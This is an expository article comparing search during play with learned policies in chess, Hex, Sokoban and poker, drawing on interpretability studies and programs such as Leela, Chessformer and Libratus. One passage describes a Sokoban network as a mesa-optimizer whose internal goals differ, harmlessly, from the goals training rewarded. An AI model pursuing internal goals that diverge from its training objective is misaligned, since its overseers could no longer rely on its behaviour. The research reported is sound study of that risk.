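Ruoss and colleagues describe their program as playing without explicit search, which is accurate in that it never builds a tree of future positions. But its training depended on Stockfish searching for 50 milliseconds to score each of 15.3 billion moves. One copy of Stockfish would need about 8,864 days, or 24 years, to score them all.

The program also compares every legal move before it chooses. This takes about 30 network evaluations per move, similar to a one-ply search, though the program does not construct the resulting positions. On one of Google's chips, the largest network took an average of 57 milliseconds to choose a move. Leela's tree search, with 400 simulations, took only about twice as long, 116 milliseconds, and Leela rated 559 points higher in the tournament.

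### Repetition and won games

A chess game can end in a draw if the same position occurs three times. The network receives only the current position, so it could repeat moves in a winning position without detecting the risk of a draw. The researchers added a check that sets a move's value to 50% if it would make a position occur for the third time. This stops the program from completing the repetition by mistake, but it still cannot steer away from positions in which its opponent can force one.

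The network also had trouble finishing games it was winning. The training data gives every forced mate a value of 100%, however long it takes. The top bin starts at 99.2%, which corresponds to a lead of about 13 pawns, so a mate in three, a mate in five and a huge material lead all get nearly identical values. In one game, the smallest network could have mated in three moves but played a check that led to mate in five. The network has no memory of its previous plan, so it might switch to another on the next move, and each extra move gives it another chance to blunder.

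The remedy was to use Stockfish again when the network's five best moves all score above 99%. If Stockfish confirms that they win, the program plays the one Stockfish ranks highest. Stockfish, which relies on search, therefore chose some of the moves in the Lichess games, though only in positions that were already overwhelmingly favourable.

### Chessformer without search

Chessformer avoids the first problem by taking the previous seven positions as input, with markers for repetitions. Monroe and colleagues trained the 191-million-parameter version on Leela's self-play games, in which a search guided by an older network examined about 600 positions per move. Like AlphaGo Zero's network, the new one learned from the search's visit counts and the results of the games. In early experiments, the type of network that guided the search made almost no difference to the trained network's strength.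 The strength of the search seemed to matter much more.

To test Chessformer without search, the team closely followed the earlier ChessBench evaluation. Each pair of programs played 200 games, and all the programs attempted the same 10,000 puzzles. The team set the rating scale by giving the 270-million-parameter network its earlier rating of 2,299. Chessformer and Leela's older convolutional network each played in two ways, by following the policy directly and by comparing the values of the positions after each legal move.

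| Network | How it chose moves | Rating | Puzzles solved | Operations per move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chessformer | Policy | 2,374 | 93.5% | 7.6 billion |
| Chessformer | Position values | 2,466 | 97.2% | 152 billion |
| Leela's convolutional network | Policy | 2,096 | 82.1% | 12.5 billion |
| Leela's convolutional network | Position values | 2,168 | 92.5% | 249 billion |
| ChessBench, 270 million parameters | Move values | 2,299 | 94.2% | 427 billion |

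Chessformer's policy rated 75 points higher than the ChessBench network while using about 1/56 of the computation. The rating lead is less certain than the reduction in computation, because each rating has a margin of error of about 37 points. Part of the improvement comes from the design: the ChessBench network reads the board as a line of text, while Chessformer has a component that learns how squares relate to each other in a given position, for example along a diagonal. In a test with much smaller networks, that component added 83 points over a standard way of encoding the squares.

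Even Chessformer's better result is almost 400 points below the 2,858 that Leela reached with 400 simulations in the original ChessBench tournament. The two tournaments had different players, so this comparison is approximate.

Ratings of these networks vary a great deal from test to test. In *CHSM8*, Badanin (2026) ran each of the three ChessBench networks for 1,000 games against Stockfish limited to a rating of 2,000. The 9-million-parameter network rated 2,403, the 136-million one 2,584 and the 270-million one 2,505, so the largest no longer came first. A rating of 2,584 here means scoring about 97%, so it depends on a small number of lost points. All three rated above Maia-3, which learned from human moves and rated 2,271 in the same test.

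This variation is a reason to be careful with the label "grandmaster". Ruoss and colleagues use it for their model's blitz rating against humans. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (2026) applies it to a Leela policy, based on mate puzzles and a 5–0 win against a human rated above 2100. A player rated 200 points above that opponent would win all five games about a quarter of the time, ignoring draws. Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, prefer "master" and note that nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls, which give human players hours to calculate.

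### What more training can replace

*Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) measured more generally how much extra training compute can reduce the need for search during play. Jones used the AlphaZero method to train about 200 networks to play Hex on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, and saved 2,800 snapshots during training. Hex suited the experiment because the board can grow without any change to the rules, and because an existing program, MoHex, plays perfectly on boards up to 9×9.

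With the search fixed at 64 simulations, ten times as much training compute added about 500 rating points, until the programs approached perfect play. Jones then took networks trained on the 9×9 board and varied the search between 1 and 512 positions per move. At a constant playing strength, ten times as much training replaced about fifteen times as much computation during play. Since log₁₀ 15 is about 1.18, this means

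play-time compute ∝ (training compute)^(−1.18)

Suppose three programs are equally strong, and all use a network that needs 500,000 operations to evaluate a position. Jones found that a network of this size could learn perfect play on the 9×9 board. The training budgets here are made up, but the exchange rate is Jones's:

| Training operations | Operations per move | Positions searched per move |
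|---|---|---|
| 10^15 | 150 million | 300 |
| 10^16 | 10 million | 20 |
| 10^17 | 0.67 million | about 1 |

The second program takes 9 × 10^15 more operations to train than the first, but it uses 140 million fewer on each move. The savings make up for the extra training after about 64 million moves, or more than 1.5 million games. The third program takes another 9 × 10^16 operations to train and saves only 9.3 million more per move, so making up for its extra training takes nearly 10 billion moves. No further savings are possible after that, because the program has to evaluate at least one position per move.

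Jones had expected play to need much less computation than training, and was surprised that computation could be traded between the two at such similar rates. Jones suggests this is because a search only has to improve the choice in one position, while training has to improve choices across all the positions the program might meet.

If the same rate applied to Go, AlphaGo Zero's raw network would need about 530 times as much training to match its own 1,600-simulation search. There are good reasons to doubt that the rate applies. A tiny network can learn perfect play on a 9×9 Hex board, so search has little to add once training is complete. The training needed for perfect play rose sevenfold with each step in board size, and if that continued, a 19×19 board would need about 280 million times as much as a 9×9 one.

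Later work on other small games supports only part of the result. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) notes that strength also rises predictably with training compute in Connect Four and Pentago. But *Scaling Laws for a Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Model* (2022) found that AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero fell well below the curve fitted to those two games. The curve may not apply to games as large as Go and chess, or DeepMind's networks may have been too small for the amount of training they got. Neither finding shows how much search extra training would replace in the larger games.

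Braun gives a small example from chess in which a hundred times as many simulations did not make up for a weaker network. A much smaller network, distilled from the one described earlier, was rated 2,873 with 100,000 simulations per move, while the original was rated 2,925 with only 1,000. However, each simulation takes less compute with the smaller network.

### When compression pays

Compression makes most sense when a program has to make very many decisions. Labelling ChessBench took as much Stockfish time as choosing roughly half a billion moves at 1.5 seconds each. A network that replaces Stockfish has to choose more than that many moves before it saves any computation, because training and running the network also take computation. Stockfish's own small network is an extreme case where compression is worthwhile, because the engine can examine hundreds of millions of positions a second.

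Compressing search into a network also helps when each decision has to be fast. In the ChessBench timing tests, Leela took 4.3 milliseconds to choose a move with its policy alone and about 27 times as long with 400 simulations.

The compressed networks do worst in positions that call for a long, exact calculation. Miłosz and colleagues tested the released Leela version of Chessformer, without search, on positions with a forced mate. A solution counted only if every move kept the mate. The last column estimates how often the network found the first move, assuming that the rest of a mate in five is as hard as an ordinary mate in four, and so on:

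| Forced mate in | Solved | First move found (estimate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 move | 99.9% | 99.9% |
| 2 moves | 98.8% | 98.9% |
| 3 moves | 92.6% | 93.7% |
| 4 moves | 77.2% | 83.3% |
| 5 moves | 58.0% | 75.2% |

The network solves fewer long mates partly because it must get more moves right and partly because the first move is harder to find. It solved 60% of 20,000 puzzles rated 2400 or higher.

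Miłosz and colleagues argue that imitating a search is the wrong training goal for a network that will play without one, because the search's visit counts are only a rough guide to the best move for such a network. They therefore trained Chessformer further on games it played against itself without search. Their main method raised its accuracy on mates in four from 77% to 81%, but the best version gained only about 17 rating points, with a margin of error of 8.

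The extra training mostly corrected near misses. In 390 of the positions the original network got wrong, it had given the right move a probability below 5%, and the two versions the team examined most closely fixed none of these. Training directly on puzzle solutions improved tactics more, raising accuracy on the hard puzzles from 60% to 68%, but it lowered the network's playing strength by 258 rating points.

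A program could search only in positions where the network is likely to fail, but the network's evaluations may do little to identify them. In the positions that the extra training fixed, the original network typically rated the game as nearly equal, although it had a winning move.

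## Lookahead inside the network

A network that plays well without search might do it by recognising patterns. Positions with an exposed king often call for similar moves, as do positions where a knight can attack two pieces at once, and training could teach a network thousands of such associations. Or the network's layers might work out some of the moves that would follow. Both methods can lead to the same move, so to tell them apart researchers have to examine the network's activations, the numbers it computes on the way to its answer.

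Leela's policy network suits this work because it keeps a separate list of activations for each of the 64 squares and updates every list in each layer. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied a version with 15 layers and 109 million parameters. The network's final score for a move depends only on the lists for the square the piece leaves and the square where it lands. The team guessed that the network would also store future moves in the lists for the squares those moves involve.

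In one of the puzzles, White wins by moving a knight to g6. Black has to take it with a pawn, and White's rook then gives checkmate on h4. If Leela looks ahead, its activations for h4 should affect whether it plays the knight move, even though nothing happens on h4 until the third move, counting both players' moves.

### Three tests of lookahead

Jenner and colleagues wanted puzzles that could not be solved with simple patterns. They started with 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, each with a single winning move, and kept those whose best line was at least three plies long. They removed the puzzles that a smaller, weaker Leela network solved. They also removed those that the main network failed to solve, since it might not have represented the right line at all. This left about 22,500 puzzles.

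Their first test, activation patching, replaces part of one calculation with the matching part of another. For each puzzle, the team made a small change to the position, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's choice of move but hardly affected the weaker network. They then ran Leela on the original puzzle, replacing one square's activations at one layer with those from the changed position. If this makes the right move less likely, the network was using information stored on that square.

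The team measured the effect in log odds, log(p / (1 − p)), where p is the probability of the right move. In layer 10, disturbing the landing square of the third move lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. The changed square and the landing square of the first move also matter, for obvious reasons. Disturbing even the most influential of the other 61 squares in each puzzle lowered the log odds by only 0.55 on average, enough to reduce 50% to 37%.

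The second test, attention ablation, cuts connections between squares by setting their strength to zero. Each layer has 24 attention heads, which pass information from one square to another, and each head has 4,096 connections, one for each ordered pair of squares. One head in layer 12 often carried information from the landing square of the third move back to that of the first (from h4 to g6 in the example). Cutting this one connection, out of about 1.5 million in the network, lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of the puzzles; a fall of 1.5 reduces a probability of 50% to 18%.

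Other heads seem to help work out what a piece could do after it moves. Jenner and colleagues found 78 heads whose connections follow the moves of a knight, a bishop or a rook. In puzzles longer than three plies, they cut the connections leading out of the third move's landing square, but only in heads that matched the piece landing there. The log odds fell by at least 1.5 in 60% of these puzzles. Cutting the same connections in heads for other pieces had little effect.

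The third test used a probe, a small model trained to read a particular fact from another network's activations. The probe was given the landing square of the first move and had to identify the landing square of the third. It was right 92% of the time, while probes trained on a Leela network with random weights were right 15% of the time. The gap shows that the probe did not simply compute the answer itself. A probe can pick up information that the network never uses, but the first two tests show that Leela's choice depends on what it stores about the third move.

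### Longer lines and alternatives

Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, applied the same methods to puzzles with lines of five and seven plies. In most types of five-ply puzzle, disturbing the landing square of the fifth move affected the network's choice. The seventh move, which is the player's fourth, seems to be near the limit of the network's lookahead. Probes could still locate it more often than in a random network, but with low accuracy.

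The head that carries information back from the third move also carries it back from the fifth. It responds mainly to sequences in which a player moves to a square, the opponent captures there, and the player then moves somewhere else. These sequences can come at the start of the line or later. This head matters most when the line ends in checkmate, while a different head matters more in other puzzles.

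Cruz also looked for signs that Leela considers more than one line. In 609 puzzles with two good first moves, the network gave each a probability of about one half. Disturbing the third move of one line often made the first move of the other line more likely, as expected if the future of each line affects the choice. But this could happen without the network comparing the lines directly, because the probabilities must add up to 1, so lowering one move's probability raises the other's.

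A newer Leela network also seems to assess moves largely separately. *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* identifies the 100 internal features that most influence each of the network's top two moves. On average, the two sets shared only 7% of their features. This result is compatible with a simple form of search, since a one-ply search also scores each move separately before picking the best, but it is equally compatible with a network that matches each move to its own set of patterns.

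### Calculation or patterns?

A sceptic can explain much of the chess evidence without assuming that the network calculates. A network trained on many knight sacrifices might learn the whole combination as one pattern, including the rook's move to h4. Disturbing h4 would then disrupt that pattern, and a probe could read the rook move from the pattern. Cruz accepts that these methods cannot settle whether the network plans or relies on sophisticated pattern matching.

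Leela's internal structure gives some reason to think it calculates combinations rather than recalling them. If it had memorised each combination separately, we would have no particular reason to expect one head to handle the third and fifth moves in the same way, or the knight heads to matter when a knight arrives on a square. These results suggest that Leela has reusable parts that work across many positions. However, searching involves comparing several lines, and Jenner and colleagues did not test whether Leela does this or only follows one good line.

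Jenner and colleagues also used unusual puzzles. They kept only 2.5% of an initial set of 900,000, which were already tactical positions with a single winning move. In 83% of the remaining puzzles, the opponent's reply lands on the square the player has just moved to, usually to capture a sacrificed piece, compared with 47% before the selection. The effects were weaker in the other 17%. These experiments do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary positions, and Jenner and colleagues do not claim that it always does.

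Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting places, offers another test because it produces unfamiliar positions. The rules of movement are the same, so a network that mostly calculated should still play it fairly well. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (2025) reports that the largest ChessBench network falls to near amateur level. This is some evidence that the network relies on learned patterns, but it applies only to that network, and poor judgement of unfamiliar positions could cause the same fall even if some lookahead still worked.

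### Solutions lost in the last layers

Even a working lookahead mechanism does not guarantee the right move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) studied the same Leela network with the logit lens. This method skips the updates from all layers after a chosen point and sends the activations straight to the part of the network that scores moves, which gives a policy for each layer. In a tournament between these policies, the layer 10 policy was rated 1,082, the second-to-last layer's policy 1,670, and the full network 2,268.

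Some of the earlier policies solved puzzles that the full network got wrong. Sandmann and colleagues found 8,648 of these "forgotten puzzles", using otherwise much the same selection rules as Jenner and colleagues. They also required the full network to give each of the player's later moves a probability above 50% once the earlier ones were on the board, so Leela could finish these combinations even though it did not choose the first move.

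About 87% of these combinations involve a sacrifice, and nearly half end in checkmate. In 68% of the puzzles, the network's final choice is a quiet move instead. In 97% of the puzzles, Leela's value function rates the position after the correct move higher than the position after the policy's move. Comparing those two positions, as a one-ply search does, would have corrected nearly all of these errors.

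The team repeated the three lookahead tests on the forgotten puzzles and got similar results. The landing square of the third move still had an unusually large effect. Cutting the single connection in layer 12 again lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. Probes found the third move up to 79% of the time, compared with 90% in puzzles the network solved.

Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the later layers favour safety too strongly. To measure this, they used an old version of Stockfish's hand-written formulas for scoring features such as king safety and threats. For each layer's policy, they calculated how much its moves would change each feature on average. The early and middle layers favoured threats against the opponent, while the later ones increasingly favoured protecting the player's own king and reducing the opponent's threats.

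They then tested the explanation by steering the network, which means adding a fixed list of numbers to its activations. This list made Leela put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. When they applied it at the second-to-last layer, the network solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the same change let the network solve 519 that it had previously failed, but made it fail 129 that it had previously solved.

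With steering, the network solved 62.4% of the forgotten puzzles in the general set, but also 34.4% of those that no layer had solved before, so steering did more than restore lost solutions. It seems to have made the network more willing to attack, which helps in puzzles because so many solutions are sacrifices. Sacrifices work less often in ordinary games. Removing the last layer, where most of the solutions disappear, would be a poor fix because that layer also adds about 600 rating points to the network's play.

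Miłosz and colleagues cite the lost solutions as evidence that search results are the wrong training target for a network that plays alone. But when Sandmann and colleagues ran Leela's training search on the forgotten puzzles, it gave the right move an average of 93.1% of its visits, so training on these positions would have taught the network the solutions. The network more likely lost them because safe moves were usually right in the positions it did train on, and it applies the same preference in rare positions where they are wrong.

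Finding Leela's lookahead mechanism is therefore not enough to predict its move, and a wrong move does not show that the network failed to find the solution. *Extracting Search Trees from LLM Reasoning Traces Reveals Myopic Planning* (2026) reports a related gap in language models, which write out deeper lines of play than they act on. Search during play can recover Leela's lost solutions, but it needs more simulations with the final policy than with the second-to-last layer's policy, because the final policy gives the right move too little probability.

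### Plans in Sokoban

Sokoban networks provide clearer evidence of planning. The player has to push four boxes onto four targets in a small walled grid and cannot pull boxes, so one push into a corner can make a level impossible to finish.

In *An Investigation of Model-Free Planning*, Guez, Mirza and colleagues (2019) trained a network to play Sokoban by trial and error, with no search to copy and no built-in planner. The network is recurrent, meaning it carries memory from one step to the next, and its three layers run three times before each move. After a billion training steps, it solved 99% of new levels, compared with 96% for a large conventional network and 84% for one designed to simulate future moves.

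Guez and colleagues judged planning by behaviour, arguing that a planner should cope with new situations, learn from relatively little data and improve with extra computing time. Their network did all three. A large enough collection of learned rules might produce the same behaviour, so later researchers examined network activations.

Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, require that a planning network form plans, evaluate them by predicting their consequences, and let them influence its actions. They trained probes to read, for every square, which way the player would next enter it and which way a box would next leave it. Drawn on the grid, the predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The network extended these routes forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels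 it first formed a route that would not work, then replaced it.

To test whether the plans influenced behaviour, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. The network normally took the short route. The team then added the probes' own directions to its activations, marking the short route as unused and the start of the long route as planned. This table shows how often the network then solved the level by the long route, when the team made the change in the third layer:

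| Route the team tried to change | Using the probes' directions | Using random directions |
|---|---|---|
| The player's | 98.8% | 27.8% |
| A box's | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The evidence that the network evaluates its plans is weaker, because it comes mainly from examples in which the network replaces a bad route with a better one.

The network plans better when researchers give it extra time by showing it the same position several times before letting it move. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) reports that six of these thinking steps raised the success rate by 4.7%. In levels that the network solved only with the extra steps, without them it pushed its first box onto a target about four steps too early. The extra time let it develop a longer plan before making a push that it could not undo.

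The network also learned to gain time for planning. It sometimes walks in a circle near the start of a level, although it loses points with every step. Its plans improve faster during these circles than at comparable moments, and giving it six thinking steps at the start removed about 75% of the early circles. When Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues trained versions that lost fewer points for waiting than for walking, the networks replaced many of the circles with waiting.

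The same team found strong evidence of plans but not of search, because they saw no sign that the network assigned values to competing plans and compared them. They had low confidence in this negative result because the network might have used a form of search that their probes could not detect.

In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) later found a mechanism for choosing between routes. They examined the network's 96 channels, each of which holds one number for every square. In 59 of them, the path channels, a high number means that a box or the player will move in a particular direction from that square. Erasing the contents of 37 randomly chosen path channels reduced the success rate by 41.3%, while erasing the 37 non-path channels reduced it by only 10.5%.

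The network builds a plan in four steps:

1. It marks a few squares of possible path next to the boxes, the player and the targets.
2. It extends each path a few squares at a time, preferring to continue straight ahead.
3. Where a path meets an obstacle, negative numbers spread back along it and erase it, which lets another path develop.
4. Where two paths leave the same square in different directions, the stronger one suppresses the other.

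The team confirmed the fourth step in a level with two equally good routes. Normally one route soon replaced the other, but both routes stayed active when the team cut the connections between the two directions.

The network develops alternative routes and eliminates all but one, which goes further than representing a single future line. Its comparison is crude, however, because its activations do not measure route length. It usually keeps the shorter route because that route connects a box to a target sooner. The researchers exploited this to make the network take the longer of two routes.

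Sokoban is also easier to study than chess because it has no opponent and each push has an obvious place on the grid. The Sokoban network is small, with about 1.3 million parameters, and can improve its plan over several steps, whereas Leela computes its move in a single pass through its layers.

Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues describe their network as a mesa-optimizer, a term from AI safety research for a trained system that pursues goals through its own internal reasoning. Researchers worry that such a system's goals could differ from the ones its training rewarded. This network's goals do differ, though harmlessly, because training penalised every step but the values in the path channels don't depend on a route's length.

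The researchers also used their findings to help the network solve a 40×40 level, although it had trained only on 10×10 grids, where paths are short. They multiplied the weights that extend paths by 1.4, which kept longer paths stable.

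## Looking ahead when information is hidden

Chess and Go players see the whole board, so each position has one value under perfect play. Poker players cannot see each other's cards, which makes even a perfect value function a poor guide for search.

### Why ordinary search fails

In a small card game, two players each put one chip into the pot. The first player gets an ace or a queen with equal probability, and the second always gets a king. The first player can check, in which case the higher card wins the pot, or bet one more chip. If the first player bets, the second can fold or pay one chip to call.

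Calling loses one chip to an ace and gains three from a queen, so it pays if more than a quarter of the bets are bluffs. That happens when the first player bets with more than a third of queens. The last three columns show the first player's average winnings in chips:

| First player bets a queen | Second player's reply to a bet | With an ace | With a queen | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never | Always folds | 2 | 0 | 1 |
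| One time in three | Calls two times in three | 2.67 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Always | Always calls | 3 | −1 | 1 |

The first player always bets with an ace, but how much the bet earns depends on what that player would have done with a queen. A program therefore cannot work out the value of a move from its actual hand alone, so it has to plan for every hand it might have held.

The middle row is a Nash equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which neither player can gain by changing alone. Two-player poker programs aim for an equilibrium because, if the players alternate seats, an equilibrium strategy does not lose on average, whatever the opponent does. Researchers measure how far a strategy is from equilibrium by its exploitability, which is how much more it would lose to the best possible counter-strategy than an equilibrium strategy would.

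*Depth-Limited Solving for Imperfect-Information Games* (Brown, Sandholm and Amos, 2018) uses a version of rock-paper-scissors to show how search goes wrong. A win earns one point, or two if either player chose scissors. At equilibrium, each player chooses rock 40% of the time, paper 40% and scissors 20%.

Suppose a program searches one ply deep and uses a perfect value function to evaluate each choice. Against an opponent who plays the equilibrium, all three choices are worth exactly zero, so the search gives no reason to prefer the 40-40-20 mixture to any other. The program might choose rock 80% of the time and the others 10% each. An opponent who noticed could play paper every time and win an average of 0.6 points a game. In chess, a one-ply search with a perfect value function would be enough for perfect play.

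### Planning as if the cards were known

A simple way to search a card game is to deal the hidden cards at random, search that deal as if all the cards were face up, and average the results over many deals. This method has a flaw called strategy fusion. It assumes the program can later act differently in situations it cannot tell apart.

Suppose a face-down card is equally likely to be red or black. A program can take half a point now, or guess the colour and win one point if right and lose one if wrong. In every random deal the card is visible to the search, so it always guesses correctly and values guessing at +1. Guessing is really worth zero on average, because the program must make the same guess whichever card is there.

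Kelidari, Haghi and Salmani (2026), in *A Gold-Standard Study of What Makes a Lightweight Game-Playing Agent Strong*, tested this kind of search in Gin Rummy, in which players draw and discard cards to form sets and runs. They measured strength by the percentage of games won against a program that followed fixed rules. A fair search, which dealt the unseen cards at random, won 10% of games with 10 rollouts per move and 26% with 120. Their best trained policy won 34% without search. In direct matches, three trained policies each won 66–69% of games against a fair search with 60 rollouts.

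Strategy fusion probably explains some of this result, but the search also dealt the unseen cards uniformly at random, ignoring what the opponent's play revealed about them. Its win rate was still rising at 120 rollouts, so more rollouts might have let it match the policy. But at 60 rollouts it already took a second or two per move, compared with 0.0003 seconds for the policy.

When Kelidari and colleagues gave the search access to the real cards, it won 85% of games with 120 rollouts. The gap between 26% and 85% overstates the value of the hidden information, because access to the cards also removes strategy fusion. A policy that received the opponent's hand as an extra input during training and play did no better than one without it.

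### A blueprint for the whole game

Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm of Carnegie Mellon University built programs that play the two-player form of no-limit Texas hold'em, the most popular kind of poker. Each player has two private cards, and up to five shared cards appear over four betting rounds. With the stakes used in research, the game has about 10^161 decision points, so no computer can plan for each one.

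Brown and Sandholm's (2017) program Libratus first computes a complete but approximate strategy, called the blueprint, for a simplified version of poker. This version leaves out most bet sizes and groups similar hands together. In the last betting round, for example, it sorts 2.4 billion possible hands into 1.25 million groups.

The program finds the blueprint by playing this simplified game against itself with a method called counterfactual regret minimization. After a hand, it works out what its other moves would have earned. If it called and won $50 when a raise would have won $100, its regret for not raising goes up by 50. The next time it is in the same situation, it chooses among the moves with positive total regret, with probabilities proportional to those totals. Its average strategy over all hands gets closer to an equilibrium.

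A blueprint works well early in a hand, where the simplified game can be detailed. Later it has to treat different hands as identical and round an opponent's unusual bet to the nearest size in the simplified game. Moravčík, Schmid and colleagues (2017) report in *DeepStack* that four leading programs of this type would each lose at least 300 big blinds per 100 hands to an opponent who exploited their weaknesses, at least four times what they would lose by folding every hand. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start a hand.

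### Re-solving the current hand

Libratus replaces the blueprint when play reaches the third betting round, or earlier if little betting remains. It builds a more detailed model of the rest of the hand, without grouping cards, and solves it while the opponent waits.

Libratus cannot solve this part of the game, known as a subgame, in isolation. Earlier programs assumed the opponent had followed the blueprint up to that point, and an opponent could take advantage by playing differently. Libratus usually prevents this by adding a choice at the start of the subgame. With each possible hand, the opponent can either play on or leave with the hand's estimated value under the blueprint. Libratus then looks for a strategy that makes playing on no more attractive than leaving, whatever the hand.

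Brown and Sandholm proved that this is safe if the estimates are accurate. If no estimate is off by more than Δ, the resulting strategy is at most 2Δ more exploitable than the best strategy that differs from the blueprint only in the subgames.

In tests on smaller poker games, where exploitability can be calculated exactly, safe re-solving reduced it by more than a factor of four in every game. The unsafe method did even better in one game, but in another it made the strategy far more exploitable than the blueprint. Libratus still uses the unsafe method once, when it first reaches the third round, because that method often works well in practice.

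Libratus also solves a new subgame each time the opponent bets an amount missing from its model. In the small games, this nested re-solving was less than a tenth as exploitable as rounding the bet to a size in the model.

A chess program searches because it cannot otherwise determine the consequences of a move. Libratus already has a coarse plan that runs to the end of the hand, and it searches to replace that plan with a more precise one.

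### From Claudico to Pluribus

In 2015, Carnegie Mellon's program Claudico played 80,000 hands against four professionals. It lost by 9.1 big blinds per 100 hands, according to Brown's lecture *RL for LLMs* (2026). Strong professionals typically win about 5 big blinds per 100 hands.

Claudico could already solve the end of a hand during play. Brown told the poker magazine Card Player that the important change in Libratus was that it recomputed its strategy every time the humans bet. Libratus also began solving one betting round earlier, which required about 1,000 times more computation.

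In January 2017, Libratus played 120,000 hands over 20 days against four professionals who specialized in the two-player game. It won by 14.7 big blinds per 100 hands and beat each of them individually. Every night, it computed responses to some of the bet sizes its opponents had used most and added them to its blueprint, so the professionals' search for weaknesses helped the program fix them.

These matches do not show how much of the improvement came from re-solving, since Libratus also had a better blueprint and far more computing power. Two sets of tests against other programs isolate it better. The opponents were Baby Tartanian8 and Slumbot, which won the Annual Computer Poker Competition in 2016 and 2018. Modicum is a small program that Brown, Sandholm and Amos built to run on an ordinary four-core processor. The results are in big blinds won per 100 hands, with 95% confidence intervals:

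| Program and opponent | Blueprint only | Simple search | Full re-solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libratus against Baby Tartanian8 | −0.8 ± 1.5 | Not tested | +6.3 ± 2.8 |
| Modicum against Baby Tartanian8 | −5.7 ± 1.3 | −1.0 ± 0.8 | +0.6 ± 0.5 |
| Modicum against Slumbot | −1.1 ± 0.8 | −0.1 ± 1.5 | +1.1 ± 0.9 |

Re-solving improved Libratus's result against Baby Tartanian8 by about 7 big blinds and Modicum's by 6. These gains are large at this level, since Baby Tartanian8 had beaten its two closest rivals by only 1.2 and 2.4 big blinds.

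Solving the first two betting rounds to the end of the hand would take too much computation, so Modicum stops early and estimates the value of the resulting positions. The simple search gives each position a single value, which is the mistake in the rock-paper-scissors example. The full version lets the opponent choose among several ways of playing the rest of the hand. In the second round, for instance, the opponent can follow the blueprint or a version of it that folds, calls or raises more often. Modicum must then find a strategy that holds up against all of them.

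The simple search produced most of the gain against Baby Tartanian8, but neither opponent could adapt to Modicum's weaknesses. In a shortened form of hold'em where the team could calculate exploitability, searching with a single value was worse than rounding an unfamiliar bet. Searching with 16 values was almost as good as including the bet in the model from the start.

Pluribus, Brown and Sandholm's next program, used the same idea to play six-player poker. In June 2019, it played 10,000 hands against professionals usually described as among the best in the world. Fortune (2019) names Darren Elias, a four-time World Poker Tour champion, among those Pluribus beat. Brown, in *Equilibrium Finding for Large Adversarial Imperfect-Information Games*, puts Pluribus's training cost at under $150, compared with about $100,000 for Libratus. With more than two players, playing an equilibrium strategy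 no longer guarantees against losing, so the evidence for Pluribus's strength is its results.

Precomputed strategies have fallen further behind since then. Provost, Ilenic and colleagues (2026) report in *GTO Wizard Benchmark* that their company's commercial program, which computes its strategy during play, beat Slumbot by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands in 2022.

### How much model size is search worth?

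Brown has used these results to argue that computation during play can replace an enormous increase in a model's size, and now applies the argument to language models. It is uncertain how large an increase a given amount of computation can replace. The hosts' notes to a 2025 Latent Space interview with Brown, *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*, equate one unit of test-time compute with making a model 1,000 to 10,000 times larger. For poker, Brown's 2026 lecture relies on a 2017 chart from a medium-sized version of the game, not from the matches against professionals.

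Modicum provides a rough check in the full game. Its blueprint took 700 processor-core hours to compute, against about 2 million for Baby Tartanian8's strategy. Without search, the blueprint lost to Baby Tartanian8 by 5.7 big blinds per 100 hands. With search, Modicum won by a small margin. Search made up for nearly 3,000 times less precomputation, which is within the range in the notes. But this is only one pair of programs, which also differed in other ways, and precomputation is not the same as model size. The rate at which search replaces precomputation also depends on how badly the simplified game fits the real one, so it does not obviously apply to games that need no simplification.

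### Searching over shared beliefs

Libratus and Modicum need a blueprint before they can search. ReBeL, which Brown and three colleagues introduced in 2020, learns by combining self-play with search, as AlphaZero does.

One way to look ahead when information is hidden is to treat each position as a public belief state, which combines the public actions with the probabilities that all players share about the hidden information. For example, a player might hold one card, from a two to an ace, and announce in advance a policy of betting with everything except a three. A referee looks at the card and makes the move. Before the bet, each of the 13 ranks has a probability of 1/13. After it, everyone knows that the three is impossible and that each other rank has a probability of 1/12.

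A public belief state has a definite value even though a single hidden situation does not. In the rock-paper-scissors game, "the first player chose rock" has no fixed value. "The first player chose rock with probability 80%, and paper and scissors with 10% each" is worth −0.6 to that player, because the best reply is paper. A network can learn such values, and a search can use them when it stops. DeepStack had already used this idea in poker, but ReBeL made it part of a training loop:

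1. At the current public belief state, the program builds a subgame that extends a limited number of moves ahead.
2. It solves the subgame with a method such as counterfactual regret minimization, using the value network where the subgame ends.
3. It makes a move, updates everyone's beliefs and repeats the process until the game is over.
4. It trains the value network on the final result for every public belief state along the way.

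Brown and colleagues proved that an idealised version, which stores an exact value for every belief state, approaches an equilibrium in two-player games where one player's gain is the other's loss.

The proof assumes that both players' policies are common knowledge, which would not hold against a real opponent. Suppose the program believes that its opponent plays rock 40.1% of the time, which is slightly too often, and scissors 19.9%. Its best reply is to play paper every time, and an opponent who guessed this would switch to scissors. ReBeL therefore stops solving at a random iteration and uses the beliefs from that point. The opponent does not know these beliefs, so it cannot predict the reply.

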